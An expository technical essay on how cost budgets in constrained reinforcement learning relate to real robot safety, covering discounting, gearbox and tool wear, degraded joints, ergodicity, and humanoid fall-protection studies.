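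A robot that walks upright for two seconds accumulates a credit of 1,500. If it then falls forward and the episode ends 10 steps after it crosses the limit, the fall uses up at most 750 of that credit. The robot could fall this way in every episode and still meet the requirement in each one, not just on average.

The usual remedy is to clip the cost at zero, making it $\max(0,-m)$. Upright steps then have zero cost, and a step at 90 degrees has a cost of 75 regardless of earlier steps. Markov's inequality also applies again. Clipping discards some information, because a robot at 14 degrees has the same cost as a level one. To make training respond before the robot reaches the limit, the engineer can start the cost at a smaller angle, such as 10 degrees.

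Credit is harmless for some quantities. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses a cost to make robots lift their feet high enough to clear obstacles. The cost is the negative of the foot clearance in meters, averaged over the legs, and its limit of −0.07 requires an average clearance of at least 7 centimeters. A high step can make up for a low one, but one leg can also make up for another. If three feet of a quadruped rise 10 centimeters and the fourth drags along the ground, the average is 7.5 centimeters and the robot meets the limit.

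### "Probabilistic" and "average" constraints on legged robots

Foot clearance is one of 11 constraints that Kim and colleagues used to train walking controllers in simulation for six quadrupeds and a humanoid. They divide the constraints into two types, which they call probabilistic and average. The cost for a probabilistic constraint is 0 inside a permitted range and positive outside it, and the limit applies to the average cost per step. An average constraint uses the physical quantity itself as the cost. The table gives the limits and the simulated results for Raibo, the quadruped on which they tuned the method.

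| Quantity | Type | Limit | Raibo in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle outside its range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Joint speed outside its range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torque outside its range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Contact with anything but the feet | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Body too low, too high or too tilted | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.009 |
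| Feet out of step with the intended gait | Probabilistic | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Body motion in directions not commanded | Average | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Sliding speed of feet on the ground | Average | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Average | at least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Height of the highest foot | Average | 11 cm | 9 cm |
| Difference between mirrored movements | Average | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues use probabilistic constraints for conditions that should hold at every step, or that are easier to express as a probability. They use average constraints where some amount is unavoidable, as when feet slide on slippery ground. Ideally the limit for an undesirable event would be 0, but they found that hard to satisfy with random policies and surroundings, so they used a small number instead.

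The word "probabilistic" can mislead because the probability is per step, not per episode. Raibo's controller issues 100 commands a second, so a five-second walk has 500 steps. If every such walk ended in a fall, with one step of body contact before the reset, the average would be 1/500, or 0.002 per step, which is less than a tenth of the limit. Kim and colleagues measured the same average for Raibo in simulation. Their figure may well have come from shins brushing against stairs, but falls could produce the same average.

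The joint constraints average violations over joints as well as over time. Each joint outside its range adds 1/12 to the cost of the step, because the robot has 12 joints. A single knee motor could exceed its torque limit 30% of the time without breaking the constraint if the other 11 motors never exceeded theirs. An engineer worried about that knee would give each motor its own constraint.

The researchers recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo walked outdoors along a hiking route and a campus route. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for joint torque, all far below 0.025. The torque cost is equivalent to one motor exceeding its limit for about 36 seconds, or each of the 12 motors exceeding it for about 3 seconds. These are good results for a controller trained only in simulation. They cover only what the robot's own sensors could measure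 directly, so there is no hardware figure for body contact. The averages also do not show whether the excess torque came in many brief peaks or a few long ones.

### What the discount does to late violations

Kim and colleagues state their limits per step, but their training algorithm works with a discounted sum. They convert a limit $D$ per step into a budget of $d=D/(1-\gamma)$, because the weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights add up to 100, so a limit of 0.025 becomes a budget of 2.5. Chane-Sane and colleagues likewise relate the two, since a discounted sum of 0/1 costs, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the probability that a randomly drawn step is a violation. The draw favors early steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, step 0 has a 1% chance of being drawn, and step 500 has a 0.0066% chance.

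The early steps matter so much more that a discounted limit can fail to restrict falls at all. Suppose that a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the engineer wants the robot to fall in at most 1% of its walks. Without a discount, the expected cost equals the probability of a fall, so a budget of 0.01 is exactly right. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall at step 500 has a weight of

$$0.99^{500}\approx0.0066.$$

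A robot that falls at step 500 of every episode then has an expected cost of 0.0066 and meets the budget of 0.01. The next table shows how often the budget permits a fall at each of several times, if the robot falls at no other time.

| Time of the fall, at 50 steps a second | Weight at $\gamma=0.99$ | Share of walks that may end in a fall | Weight at $\gamma=0.999$ | Share of walks that may end in a fall |
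|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 (1 s) | 0.61 | 1.7% | 0.95 | 1.1% |
| Step 100 (2 s) | 0.37 | 2.7% | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| Step 250 (5 s) | 0.081 | 12% | 0.78 | 1.3% |
| Step 500 (10 s) | 0.0066 | 100% | 0.61 | 1.6% |

A smaller budget can correct for the discount, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it would have to be about 150 times smaller to limit falls at step 500 as strictly as the original budget limits falls at step 0.

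The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the average length of an episode that has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. The discounted sum of costs equals the expected undiscounted cost of such an episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. Because the horizon is measured in steps, its duration depends on the control rate, so 100 steps last two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second and one second at Raibo's 100 commands a second. Keeping the two-second horizon at Raibo's rate would require raising $\gamma$ to 0.995.

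Discounting keeps the sum finite for tasks without a fixed end, and it makes the cost value function easier to learn, since the network does not have to predict events far in the future. But it gives later damage less weight, even though a motor that burns out after ten seconds is just as broken as one that burns out after one. If a robot has to cross a rough patch at some point, crossing it later lowers the expected cost even if the damage is the same.

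Engineers can avoid this by using an undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length, which weights every step equally. The remaining cost then depends on how many steps are left, so the value function needs the time step as an input to predict it exactly. For a robot that runs continuously, the natural alternative is the long-run average cost per step. This average treats early and late violations alike, but it gives little weight to any single event. If a leg snaps once and a technician repairs it, that accident's contribution to the average shrinks toward zero as the robot keeps walking.

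### What a published cost limit of 25 means

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often state a discounted constraint in their theory section but report an undiscounted cost in their results. These can differ greatly. For example, three policies that each commit 25 violations in a 1,000-step episode would all appear in a results table with a cost of 25. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted cost is about 22 if the violations come in the first 25 steps, about 2.5 if they are spread evenly over the episode, and about 0.001 if they come in the last 25 steps.

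The *Safety Gym* experiments made 25 a familiar cost budget. Ray and colleagues describe three ways to add up rewards and costs: a discounted sum, an undiscounted sum over a finite episode, and a long-run average. Their experiments used the undiscounted sum. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25, so a policy at the limit was unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. The benchmark prescribes no budget, because Ray and colleagues regard the threshold as a choice for the system's designer.

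Training software mixes discounted and undiscounted cost sums. *OmniSafe* is a widely used library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and its guide *Lagrangian Methods* lists a cost limit and a separate discount factor for costs. The program adjusts the Lagrange multiplier by comparing measured episode costs with the limit. The code that records those episode costs adds up each step's original cost without discounting, so the limit applies to the undiscounted sum.

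The discount enters when the program decides which actions to blame. According to OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, the Lagrangian version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, changes the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Bigl[A^R(s,a)-\lambda A^C(s,a)\Bigr].$$

Here $A^R$ and $A^C$ estimate the extra reward and cost that an action leads to, as in CPO. The cost estimate uses the discount factor. Tetteh and Fleming describe the same split between training and evaluation in the implementations they tested, which trained value functions on discounted targets but used undiscounted totals for evaluation.

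This arrangement is better than a purely discounted limit. A robot that falls at step 500 of every walk adds the full cost of each fall to the running total, and the multiplier rises if the mean is over budget. The formula also doesn't shrink the weight of late states, so it still penalizes the actions just before the fall. It works poorly when harm comes long after its cause. If a hard gait in the first second overheats a motor 400 steps later, the overheating enters the cost estimate for that gait with a weight of $0.99^{400}$, or 0.018. The multiplier may keep rising while the measured cost is over budget, but a larger multiplier mostly discourages actions that cause harm soon afterward, so the robot can become overly cautious about small scrapes and still overheat its motor.

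In a paper that follows the *Safety Gym* convention, a "cost limit of 25" therefore means that the undiscounted cost should average at most 25 per 1,000-step episode. If the cost is 1 for a step with any violation and 0 otherwise, the limit permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. If each kind of violation adds its own cost, as in the navigation tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, fewer unsafe steps can reach the limit because one step can include several violations. The same limit on the walking robot's 500-step episodes permits twice the share of unsafe time.

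## Wear and fatigue: damage that adds up across episodes

As with energy use, the owner cares about the total gradual wear over thousands of episodes, and it matters little which episodes contributed most. A budget on average cost can therefore suit wear well, provided that the cost measures wear. Common costs, such as mean torque or a count of unsafe steps, generally do not.

### How gears, bearings and tools wear out

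Many robot joints contain a strain wave gear, a compact gearbox that slows the motor and multiplies its torque. An elliptical ball bearing turns with the motor and bends a thin steel cup so that the cup's teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring. According to Machine Design's *Strain Wave Gearing*, a primer sponsored by the manufacturer Harmonic Drive, the bearing limits the gearbox's life. The teeth slide very little under load, and the stress in the cup stays below the steel's fatigue limit, the level below which repeated loading causes no cracks. This applies only if the gearbox is correctly mounted and stays within its torque limits.

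Plastic gear teeth grind down, the cable tendons in robot hands fray where they bend around pulleys, and printed plastic tools crack. Aluminum has no fatigue limit, so even small repeated loads will eventually break it.

Engineers describe such damage with a load-life curve, which gives the number of cycles $N$ that a part survives at a constant load $S$. Over a wide range of loads, the curve is often close to a power law:

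$$N(S)=a\,S^{-b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the part and its material. For ball bearings, $b$ is 3, so doubling the load divides the life by eight.

Miner's rule extends the curve to loads that vary. It adds up the fraction of life that the part uses at each load:

$$D=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cycles run at load $k$ and $N_k$ is the number that the part would survive at that load alone. The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1. Suppose a bearing survives 1,000,000 cycles at a load of 1 and therefore 125,000 at a load of 2. After 400,000 cycles at the lower load and 50,000 at the higher one, it has used 40% of its life twice over, and 20% remains. The rule is an approximation. It ignores the order of the loads, although an early overload can start a crack that later, lighter loads extend.

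### A life formula for a robot gearbox

In the engineering data for its SHD series of strain wave gears, Harmonic Drive (2019) gives this formula:

$$L_{50}=L_n\cdot\frac{n_N}{n_{av}}\cdot\left(\frac{T_N}{T_{av}}\right)^{3}.$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average life in hours, and $L_n$ is the average life at the rated speed and torque, 35,000 hours for this series. The rated input speed $n_N$ is 2,000 revolutions per minute, $n_{av}$ is the average input speed, and $T_N$ is the rated torque. The "average torque" $T_{av}$ is the cube root of the weighted average of the cubed torques in each phase of the motion, with weights for speed and duration.

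With that average written out, the formula is Miner's rule with an exponent of 3. The fraction of life that a single control step uses is

$$c_t=\frac{n_t\,\Delta t}{n_N L_n}\left(\frac{|T_t|}{T_N}\right)^{3},$$

where $n_t$ and $T_t$ are the input speed and the torque during the step and $\Delta t$ is its length in hours. This cost depends only on what the joint is doing at that moment, so it fits a CMDP without any changes. Many robots can estimate both quantities from the motor's position sensor and current.

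### Setting the budget from a maintenance interval

Suppose each knee of a walking robot has a size 20 SHD gearbox with a ratio of 100 and a rated torque of 28 newton-meters. The owner wants to replace the gearboxes every 5,000 hours of walking, or 1.8 million ten-second episodes.

The average life would be a poor basis for the budget, because about half of the gearboxes would fail before reaching it. A safer choice is $L_{10}$, the time by which only 10% have failed. Harmonic Drive puts it at about a fifth of $L_{50}$, which is 7,000 hours at the rated load. The cost formula then uses 7,000 in place of 35,000, and the budget for one episode is

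$$d=\frac{1}{1{,}800{,}000}\approx0.56\text{ millionths of a life}.$$

Walking for ten seconds at the rated speed and torque uses 0.40 millionths, so the budget allows 40% more wear than that. Because wear grows with the cube of torque, this allows only 12% more torque, or about 31 newton-meters.

Over 1.8 million episodes, the total wear stays very close to 1.8 million times the mean per episode. Assuming independent episodes, even if the standard deviation of wear per episode is as large as the mean, the standard deviation of the total is less than 0.1% of its expected value. For policy B, which has all of its cost in a tenth of its episodes, it is 0.22%. Policies A and B would therefore wear out the bearing at almost the same time, so there is no reason for an average budget to distinguish them.

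However, the catalog's other limits distinguish the policies. To do ten times the mean wear in one walk at the same speed, policy B would need a torque of about 67 newton-meters. The manufacturer limits repeated peaks to 57 newton-meters for this gearbox and requires a larger size for anything higher. The life formula applies only within such limits, so the engineer still needs a separate cap on torque.

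Differences between gearboxes matter far more than random differences between walks. If a robot has 12 of these gearboxes and each uses its full budget, the chance that all 12 survive the 5,000 hours is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, assuming independent failures. An owner who wants a 90% chance that all 12 survive has to limit each gearbox's risk of failure to about 0.9%, which requires a much smaller budget.

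### Equal average loads, unequal wear

The budget works in this example because the cost is the fraction of life used. With a different cost, the same method can fail badly. The next table shows a joint turning at constant speed under four load patterns, each with a mean of 1.0. The engineer counts a violation whenever the load exceeds 1.6, and wear follows the cubic law.

| Load | Mean load | Time in violation | Wear, relative to a constant load |
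|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 all the time | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 half the time, 1.5 the other half | 1.0 | 0% | 1.75 |
| 0.7 for 70% of the time, 1.7 for 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 1.71 |
| 0.8 for 90% of the time, 2.8 for 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 2.66 |

A budget on mean torque does not distinguish the four patterns, although the last wears out the bearing 2.66 times as fast as the first. Counting violations also misranks them, because the third pattern has the most violations but causes slightly less wear than the second, which has none. Steeper load-life curves increase these differences in wear. With an exponent of 6, the second pattern does 5.7 times the damage of a constant load.

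Some training penalties for real robots already emphasize peaks. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that fast gaits and kicks often overstressed the robot's knees and broke their gears. The researchers added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-meters, summed over time, and the resulting policies rarely broke knee gears. That penalty grows in proportion to the excess torque, while the one in *OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains a humanoid, grows with the square of excess braking power. It applies when a knee absorbs more than 150 watts in braking, so braking at 650 watts incurs four times the penalty of braking at 400.

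Both penalties discourage harsh motion, but neither is in units of life used, so an engineer cannot calculate a maintenance interval from them.

### A new budget for every episode

Wear accumulates across episodes, but the budget resets with each one. A policy trained with a budget of 0.56 millionths per walk treats a new bearing the same as one that is nearly worn out. The constraint limits only the rate of wear, so someone has to track the total.

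Suppose the robot's log shows that a bearing has used 60% of its life halfway through the maintenance interval, perhaps because the robot trained on rough ground. The remaining 40% has to last another 900,000 walks, which leaves 0.44 millionths of the bearing's life for each. If each walk uses 0.56 millionths instead, the total will reach 110%. The owner can retrain the policy with the smaller budget, give the robot easier work or replace the gearbox early.

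Harmonic Drive does state a lifetime limit for very large loads. In its worked example, each emergency stop loads a larger gearbox with 500 newton-meters for 0.15 seconds, and the gearbox may take 1,190 such stops over its life. A budget of one stop per hundred episodes would let a robot with ten-second episodes use up this allowance in about 330 hours. The bearing formula gives the same gearbox an average life of about 38,000 hours.

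A wear budget should apply to the undiscounted sum, since a load wears the bearing equally in the first second and the tenth.

### Training a robot to spare its tools

*Prolonging Tool Life* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) built a fatigue estimate into the reward for a robot arm. The arm used simple tools, not designed for either task, to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet or to press down a door handle and pull the door open. After each simulated episode, the training program divided a model of the tool into small elements and calculated how the stress in each changed over time. It broke these irregular stress histories into load cycles and applied Miner's rule with a power-law curve. The estimated remaining life was $1/D-1$ for the most damaged element, where $D$ was the damage from that episode.

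A stress cycle can begin at one step and end many steps later, so this damage, unlike the wear of the gearbox bearing, has no simple cost per step. The program therefore added a life reward at the end of each successful episode and credited part of it to earlier steps. Nobody could know the range of lives in advance, so the program continually rescaled the reward to match the range in recent episodes.

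In simulation, tools in the pushing task lasted an estimated 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as under a policy trained only for the task, depending on the tool's shape. In the door-opening task, they lasted an estimated 4.61 and 6.49 times as long. The arm learned to make contact with the stronger parts of each tool. Policies trained to minimize torque did worse, because a contact point that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a weak part of the tool.

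The researchers then ran the policies on a real UR5e arm until the tools broke. They printed the tools in plastic and cut small notches in them to speed up failure. The table gives the mean number of successful uses over three trials.

| Task and tool | Trained for the task alone | Trained to spare the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | more than 900 |
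| Door, tool 1 | 611 | more than 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

"More than" in the table means that the researchers stopped before the tool failed. The exact ratios are uncertain because each entry has only three trials, but every tool lasted at least 1.5 times as long. The tools also tended to break where the simulation had predicted the shortest life, which is good evidence that the stress calculation identified the right weak points.

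Wu and colleagues used estimated tool life in a reward rather than a budget, and averaging estimated lives can rank policies wrongly. Suppose that half of a policy's episodes each use 1/1,000 of a tool's life and the other half each use 1/9,000, always at the same spot. The estimated lives average about 5,000 uses, but the average damage is 1/1,800 per use, so the tool breaks after about 1,800 uses. A policy that always uses 1/2,000 has a lower average estimate, 2,000 uses, but its tool lasts longer. A budget on damage would rank the two policies correctly, because fractions of life add up across episodes and estimated lives do not.

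### A worn robot under an old budget

The expected cost of a policy also depends on the machine that runs it. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) simulated robots with weakened joints. They gave each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplied the policy's command to that joint by it, so a joint with a health of 0.5 received half the command. In most tests, these values stayed fixed throughout an episode.

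Policies trained on a healthy robot coped poorly with weakened joints. On a simulated two-legged Cassie robot, their reward per episode averaged about 15 on flat ground and 17 on rough ground across all the tests, but only 3.94 when six to eight of the twelve joints were weak. A policy trained to estimate each joint's health from the last ten observations and commands earned 40.50 with six to eight weak joints. Training on weakened robots without such an estimate helped much less.

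The study measured reward and task success, not cost, and left tests on real hardware to future work. Some joints in the study were completely disabled, which is far beyond ordinary wear. Still, the results suggest that a policy can behave very differently once the joints weaken, and the policy's expected cost may change too. A robot that loses its balance more often will exceed its tilt limit more often, though weaker motors could also make its steps gentler. A mean cost of 20 on a new robot therefore does not establish that the same policy's mean cost will stay below 25 after a year of use.

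Compensating for a weak joint can also wear out the others. If two motors share a load equally and one loses half its strength, the other has to carry 1.5 times its former load. Under the cubic law, its gearbox then wears about 3.4 times as fast.

Even two new robots of the same design can differ enough to affect how well a policy performs. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built robots that play video games by moving a real joystick. Policies trained on one robot did worse on an identically built second robot and joystick in all six games tested. In Pong, the paddle moved toward the ball but consistently missed it by a small margin. The measure was again reward, not cost, but an owner with several robots would be wise to check the cost budget on each one.

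### Wear and repairs in long learning runs

Wear on the same joystick robots depended heavily on how they moved, which a budget on the number of joystick movements would not capture. The servos' original plastic gears wore out, so Javed and colleagues replaced them with metal ones. Then the joysticks began to wear out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The researchers traced the problem to jerky motion and retuned the servos to move more smoothly. They also added a reflex that briefly releases a servo when its current exceeds 1.2 amperes. After that, a robot ran continuously for weeks on the same joystick without significant wear.

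*ROBEL* (2019), which describes low-cost robots for reinforcement learning, gives approximate failure counts for a year of use at two sites. One site broke 19 motors in 9,000 hours of training and the other broke 10 in 5,000 hours, or roughly one motor every 500 hours at each. These counts include the period when the robots were still under development. Repeated impacts also loosened screws. *ROBEL* separately reports the average number of joints that exceeded safety limits per episode, but it does not relate these violations to the broken motors, so it is unclear whether a budget on violations would have prevented any of the motor failures.

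Other reports are more anecdotal. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) describes a platform that completed 125,402 steps over 7.25 days before a hardware failure. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, ran 462,000 trials on 22 robot arms that learned to insert plugs, keys and other tight-fitting parts. The damage was to the parts, and learning methods with little built-in knowledge of contact forces repeatedly destroyed them.

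Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, list the failures they saw while developing a small four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour. Impacts wore down the tips of its feet, plastic gears wore out in some motors, and accumulated stress cracked the printed leg housings. The researchers added rubbery socks to the feet and reinforced the legs. During one learning run, a leg broke suddenly rather than through gradual wear, and they repaired it within ten minutes. They later noticed a missing screw, which may have shifted the load onto the part that failed.

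## Falls and breakage: damage that later safe episodes cannot undo

After the Open Ant's leg snapped, a ten-minute repair got it ready for another episode, but a cracked hip might end a large humanoid's working life. An expected cost budget doesn't distinguish between these accidents, because in the underlying model, every episode begins with a working robot.

### The reset assumption

In the formula for $J_C(\pi)$, each episode starts in a state drawn from one fixed distribution, regardless of how the previous episode ended. For the walking robot, none of these start states includes a broken leg. This is true in simulation, where the program can restore a wrecked robot by overwriting a few numbers.

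The assumption that another episode will follow holds after a harmless fall. In *Berkeley Humanoid*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a 16-kilogram two-legged robot that they could usually restart within 3 to 5 seconds of a fall. The assumption fails when a fall breaks something, because the robot then can't run the safe episodes that would bring down its average cost until someone repairs it.

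Expected cost therefore describes a large group of identical robots better than it describes any one of them. If 1,000 robots each walk once and each has a 1% chance of falling, about 10 of them fall, which is 0.01 falls per robot. A single robot should also fall about 10 times in 1,000 walks, but only if it can still walk after each fall.

An engineer could avoid the problem by treating the robot's whole working life as one episode. If a breakage has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the episode ends at the breakage, then the expected undiscounted cost is the probability that the robot ever breaks. A budget of 0.05 would then mean at least a 95% chance of survival, which is what an owner wants to know. But an episode of 1,000 walks has 500,000 control steps, compared with 500 for a single walk, and most simulated lives would contain no breakage to learn from. In practice, engineers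 train on short episodes, and someone has to work out separately what the budget means for the robot's lifetime.

### The odds of surviving 1,000 episodes

Take again a cost of 1 per fall and an undiscounted budget of 0.01. A robot that uses the whole budget falls in 1% of its episodes. Over 1,000 episodes it can expect 10 falls, and its chance of having none is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. Most falls do no lasting damage, however. If 5% of them break the robot, the chance of a breakage is $0.01\times0.05=0.0005$ per episode, and the chance of surviving all 1,000 is

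$$(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx0.61.$$

The robot meets its budget but still has a 39% chance of breaking before it finishes. Half of such robots would break within 1,386 episodes, or less than four hours of walking.

For a 95% chance of no falls in 1,000 episodes, the per-episode fall probability $p$ has to satisfy $(1-p)^{1000}=0.95$. That gives $p\approx0.00005$, or one fall in about 19,500 episodes, so the budget would have to be nearly 200 times smaller. An owner who cares only about breakages can allow more falls, depending on what fraction of them do serious damage.

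| Share of falls that break the robot | Chance of surviving 1,000 episodes with a 1% fall rate | Fall rate that gives a 95% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1 in 9,750 |
| 5% | 61% | 1 in 975 |
| 1% | 90% | 1 in 195 |

Confirming such low fall rates by experiment takes a great many trials.

These figures assume that episodes are independent, that each episode has the same chance of a fall, and that each fall has the same chance of breaking the robot. Without independence, the expected number of falls would stay the same, but the survival probabilities could change.

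The assumption can fail, for example, if some robots of the same design fall more often than others. If half of them never fall and the other half fall in 2% of episodes, the average is still 1%. But half of the robots get through 1,000 episodes without a fall, compared with 0.004% if every robot had a 1% chance of falling in each episode. An owner cannot tell from the average which kind of robot they have.

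Damage can also build up from one fall to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, dropped the joints of a humanoid from a height of 1 meter, and the unprotected ones consistently failed after about 20 drops. Suppose that a robot always breaks on its 20th fall, instead of having a 5% chance of breaking on each one. Both robots last 20 falls on average, but their chances of survival are very different:

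| Episodes, with a 1% fall rate | 5% chance of breaking per fall | Always breaks on the 20th fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 99.7% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 47% |
| 3,000 | 22% | 2% |

If damage builds up, a clean record over the first 1,000 episodes gives little reason to expect another 2,000 clean ones. The owner should therefore count falls in the maintenance log, as they would track gearbox wear.

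### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Researchers discuss irreversible damage in terms of ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a decision process ergodic if some policy can lead from any state to any other, so that every mistake can eventually be undone. A robot helicopter learning to fly does not meet this condition because it cannot recover from a crash on its own. Many exploration algorithms nevertheless relied on ergodicity and steered the machine toward whatever it had tried least. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much this way.

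Their remedy is to count a policy as safe only if the robot can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability $\delta$ when an operator recalls it at a random moment. They set $\delta$ below 1 because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break a machine. The probability also reflects uncertainty about the world. If a way back is known to exist but could lie to the left or to the right, a rover's outing is unsafe, because the rover needs one return plan that is likely to work in either case.

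Checking this requirement exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that a program can check efficiently. The program computes the best return policy, then solves a CMDP for the outing. The mathematics is the same as for a cost budget, except that the expected value being limited is the chance of getting home. The limit covers only one outing, so a helicopter that makes 1,000 independent flights at $\delta=0.99$ could have as little as a 0.004% chance of coming home from all of them.

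In the second meaning, used by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a reward process is ergodic if the average over many robots at any one step (the ensemble average) equals the average over one robot's endless run (the time average). Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, where a person wrecks the robot for good on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points compared with 80. But a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed at some point and earn nothing from then on, so its time average is zero.

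The number of trips decides which route is better. Without a replacement, the expected total after $n$ trips is

$$89.1\times\frac{1-0.99^{n}}{0.01}=8{,}910\,(1-0.99^{n})$$

on the direct route and $80n$ on the safe one. The direct route is ahead for up to 22 trips, and the safe route is ahead from the 23rd. After 1,000 trips, the totals are about 8,910 and 80,000.

The direct route looks good because the average reward for the first trip, when every robot is intact, is wrongly applied to all later trips. Averaging across robots is not the error, since both totals are averages over many robots. Only 37% of the robots survive to start the 100th trip, and the average reward for that trip, counting the destroyed robots, is 33 points. In the very long run the two averages agree, because every robot has been destroyed and earns nothing.

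In other cases the expected value misleads even over a whole lifetime. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Mean wealth grows by 5% per toss, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical player's wealth shrinks toward zero. When a standard learning algorithm chose how much to stake, the median player started with 100 and had 0.00025 left after 1,000 tosses. Training on the logarithm of wealth raised the median to 5,645.

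Damage to a robot rarely multiplies in this way, because the harm from the next fall does not depend on how much the robot has earned so far. The delivery robot is a better model for a machine that can break. It is not ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, because no command leads from "destroyed" back to "working". Its time average differs from its average on the first trip for the same reason.

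A technician with spare parts can restore both properties. Repair returns the broken robot to a working state, and over a long enough run a single robot's average includes repairs at the right frequency. How much an average cost means to an owner therefore depends on how often falls break the robot and what it takes to fix it.

### What falls do to a humanoid

The share of falls that cause a breakage differs greatly between robot designs, a difference that a budget counting only falls would not reflect. Liao and colleagues recorded 38 falls of the Berkeley Humanoid, on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. Two of the falls ended in hardware failures, which they traced to loose screws and glue. That is 5.3% of the falls, but with only two failures the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Wang and colleagues tested a much heavier humanoid, weighing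 42 kilograms. Without protection, it usually suffered a severe failure, such as a cracked housing, a damaged circuit board or a jammed motor, within its first three falls.

Three studies from 2025 trained policies that make falls less harmful. All of them used the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 meters tall that weighs 35 kilograms.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu et al., 2025) runs a small neural network alongside the robot's normal controller to detect unavoidable falls. In simulation, the network detected them 0.41 seconds before impact on average, with false alarms in 0.06% of stable states. A second policy, trained to land the robot on sturdy parts, then takes over. Its training penalty weights contact forces by how expensive and important each part is, with a weight of 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows.

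In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025), the robot learned to brace with its arms bent into triangles, which spread the impact over several joints. Rewarding bracing directly instead led the simulated robot to push its arms out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's arms.

In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from five recordings of people falling and getting up. They trained a single policy to keep a humanoid robot balanced if possible, to make it fall softly if not, and to stand it up again.

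| Study | Loads calculated in simulation | Measured on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Contact force, joint force, joint torque, impulse | Impulse |
| Shi, Lyu and Wang | Contact force, kinetic energy, joints hitting their end stops | No loads, only photographs and video |
| Xu and colleagues | Impulse and acceleration of the body, joint force | No loads, only success at standing up |

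Nearly all the evidence on loads is therefore simulated. Meng and colleagues report that in more than 5,000 simulated falls, their policy lowered the peak contact force by 68%, from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls, and by 59% compared with one that lets its joints give way against some resistance. Contact with the head or hands fell to 0.7%, from 56% or more with the other responses.

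On the real robot, motion capture showed a peak impulse of 286 newton-seconds over a tenth of a second, 22% lower than the 367 for a robot with damped joints. Impulse is force multiplied by time, so a longer, softer landing can have nearly the same impulse as a hard one but a much lower peak force. The measurement therefore does not settle whether the force reduction is real. Meng and colleagues limit their claims to flat or nearly flat ground and note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

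Xu and colleagues' trials on a real robot are more relevant to the reset assumption than to damage. Their robot stood up in all 10 trials on a flat mat and in 8 of 10 on a slippery surface. The manufacturer's controller succeeded in 10 and 7, so the advantage on real hardware was small. A robot that can stand up by itself can start another episode without help if nothing has broken.

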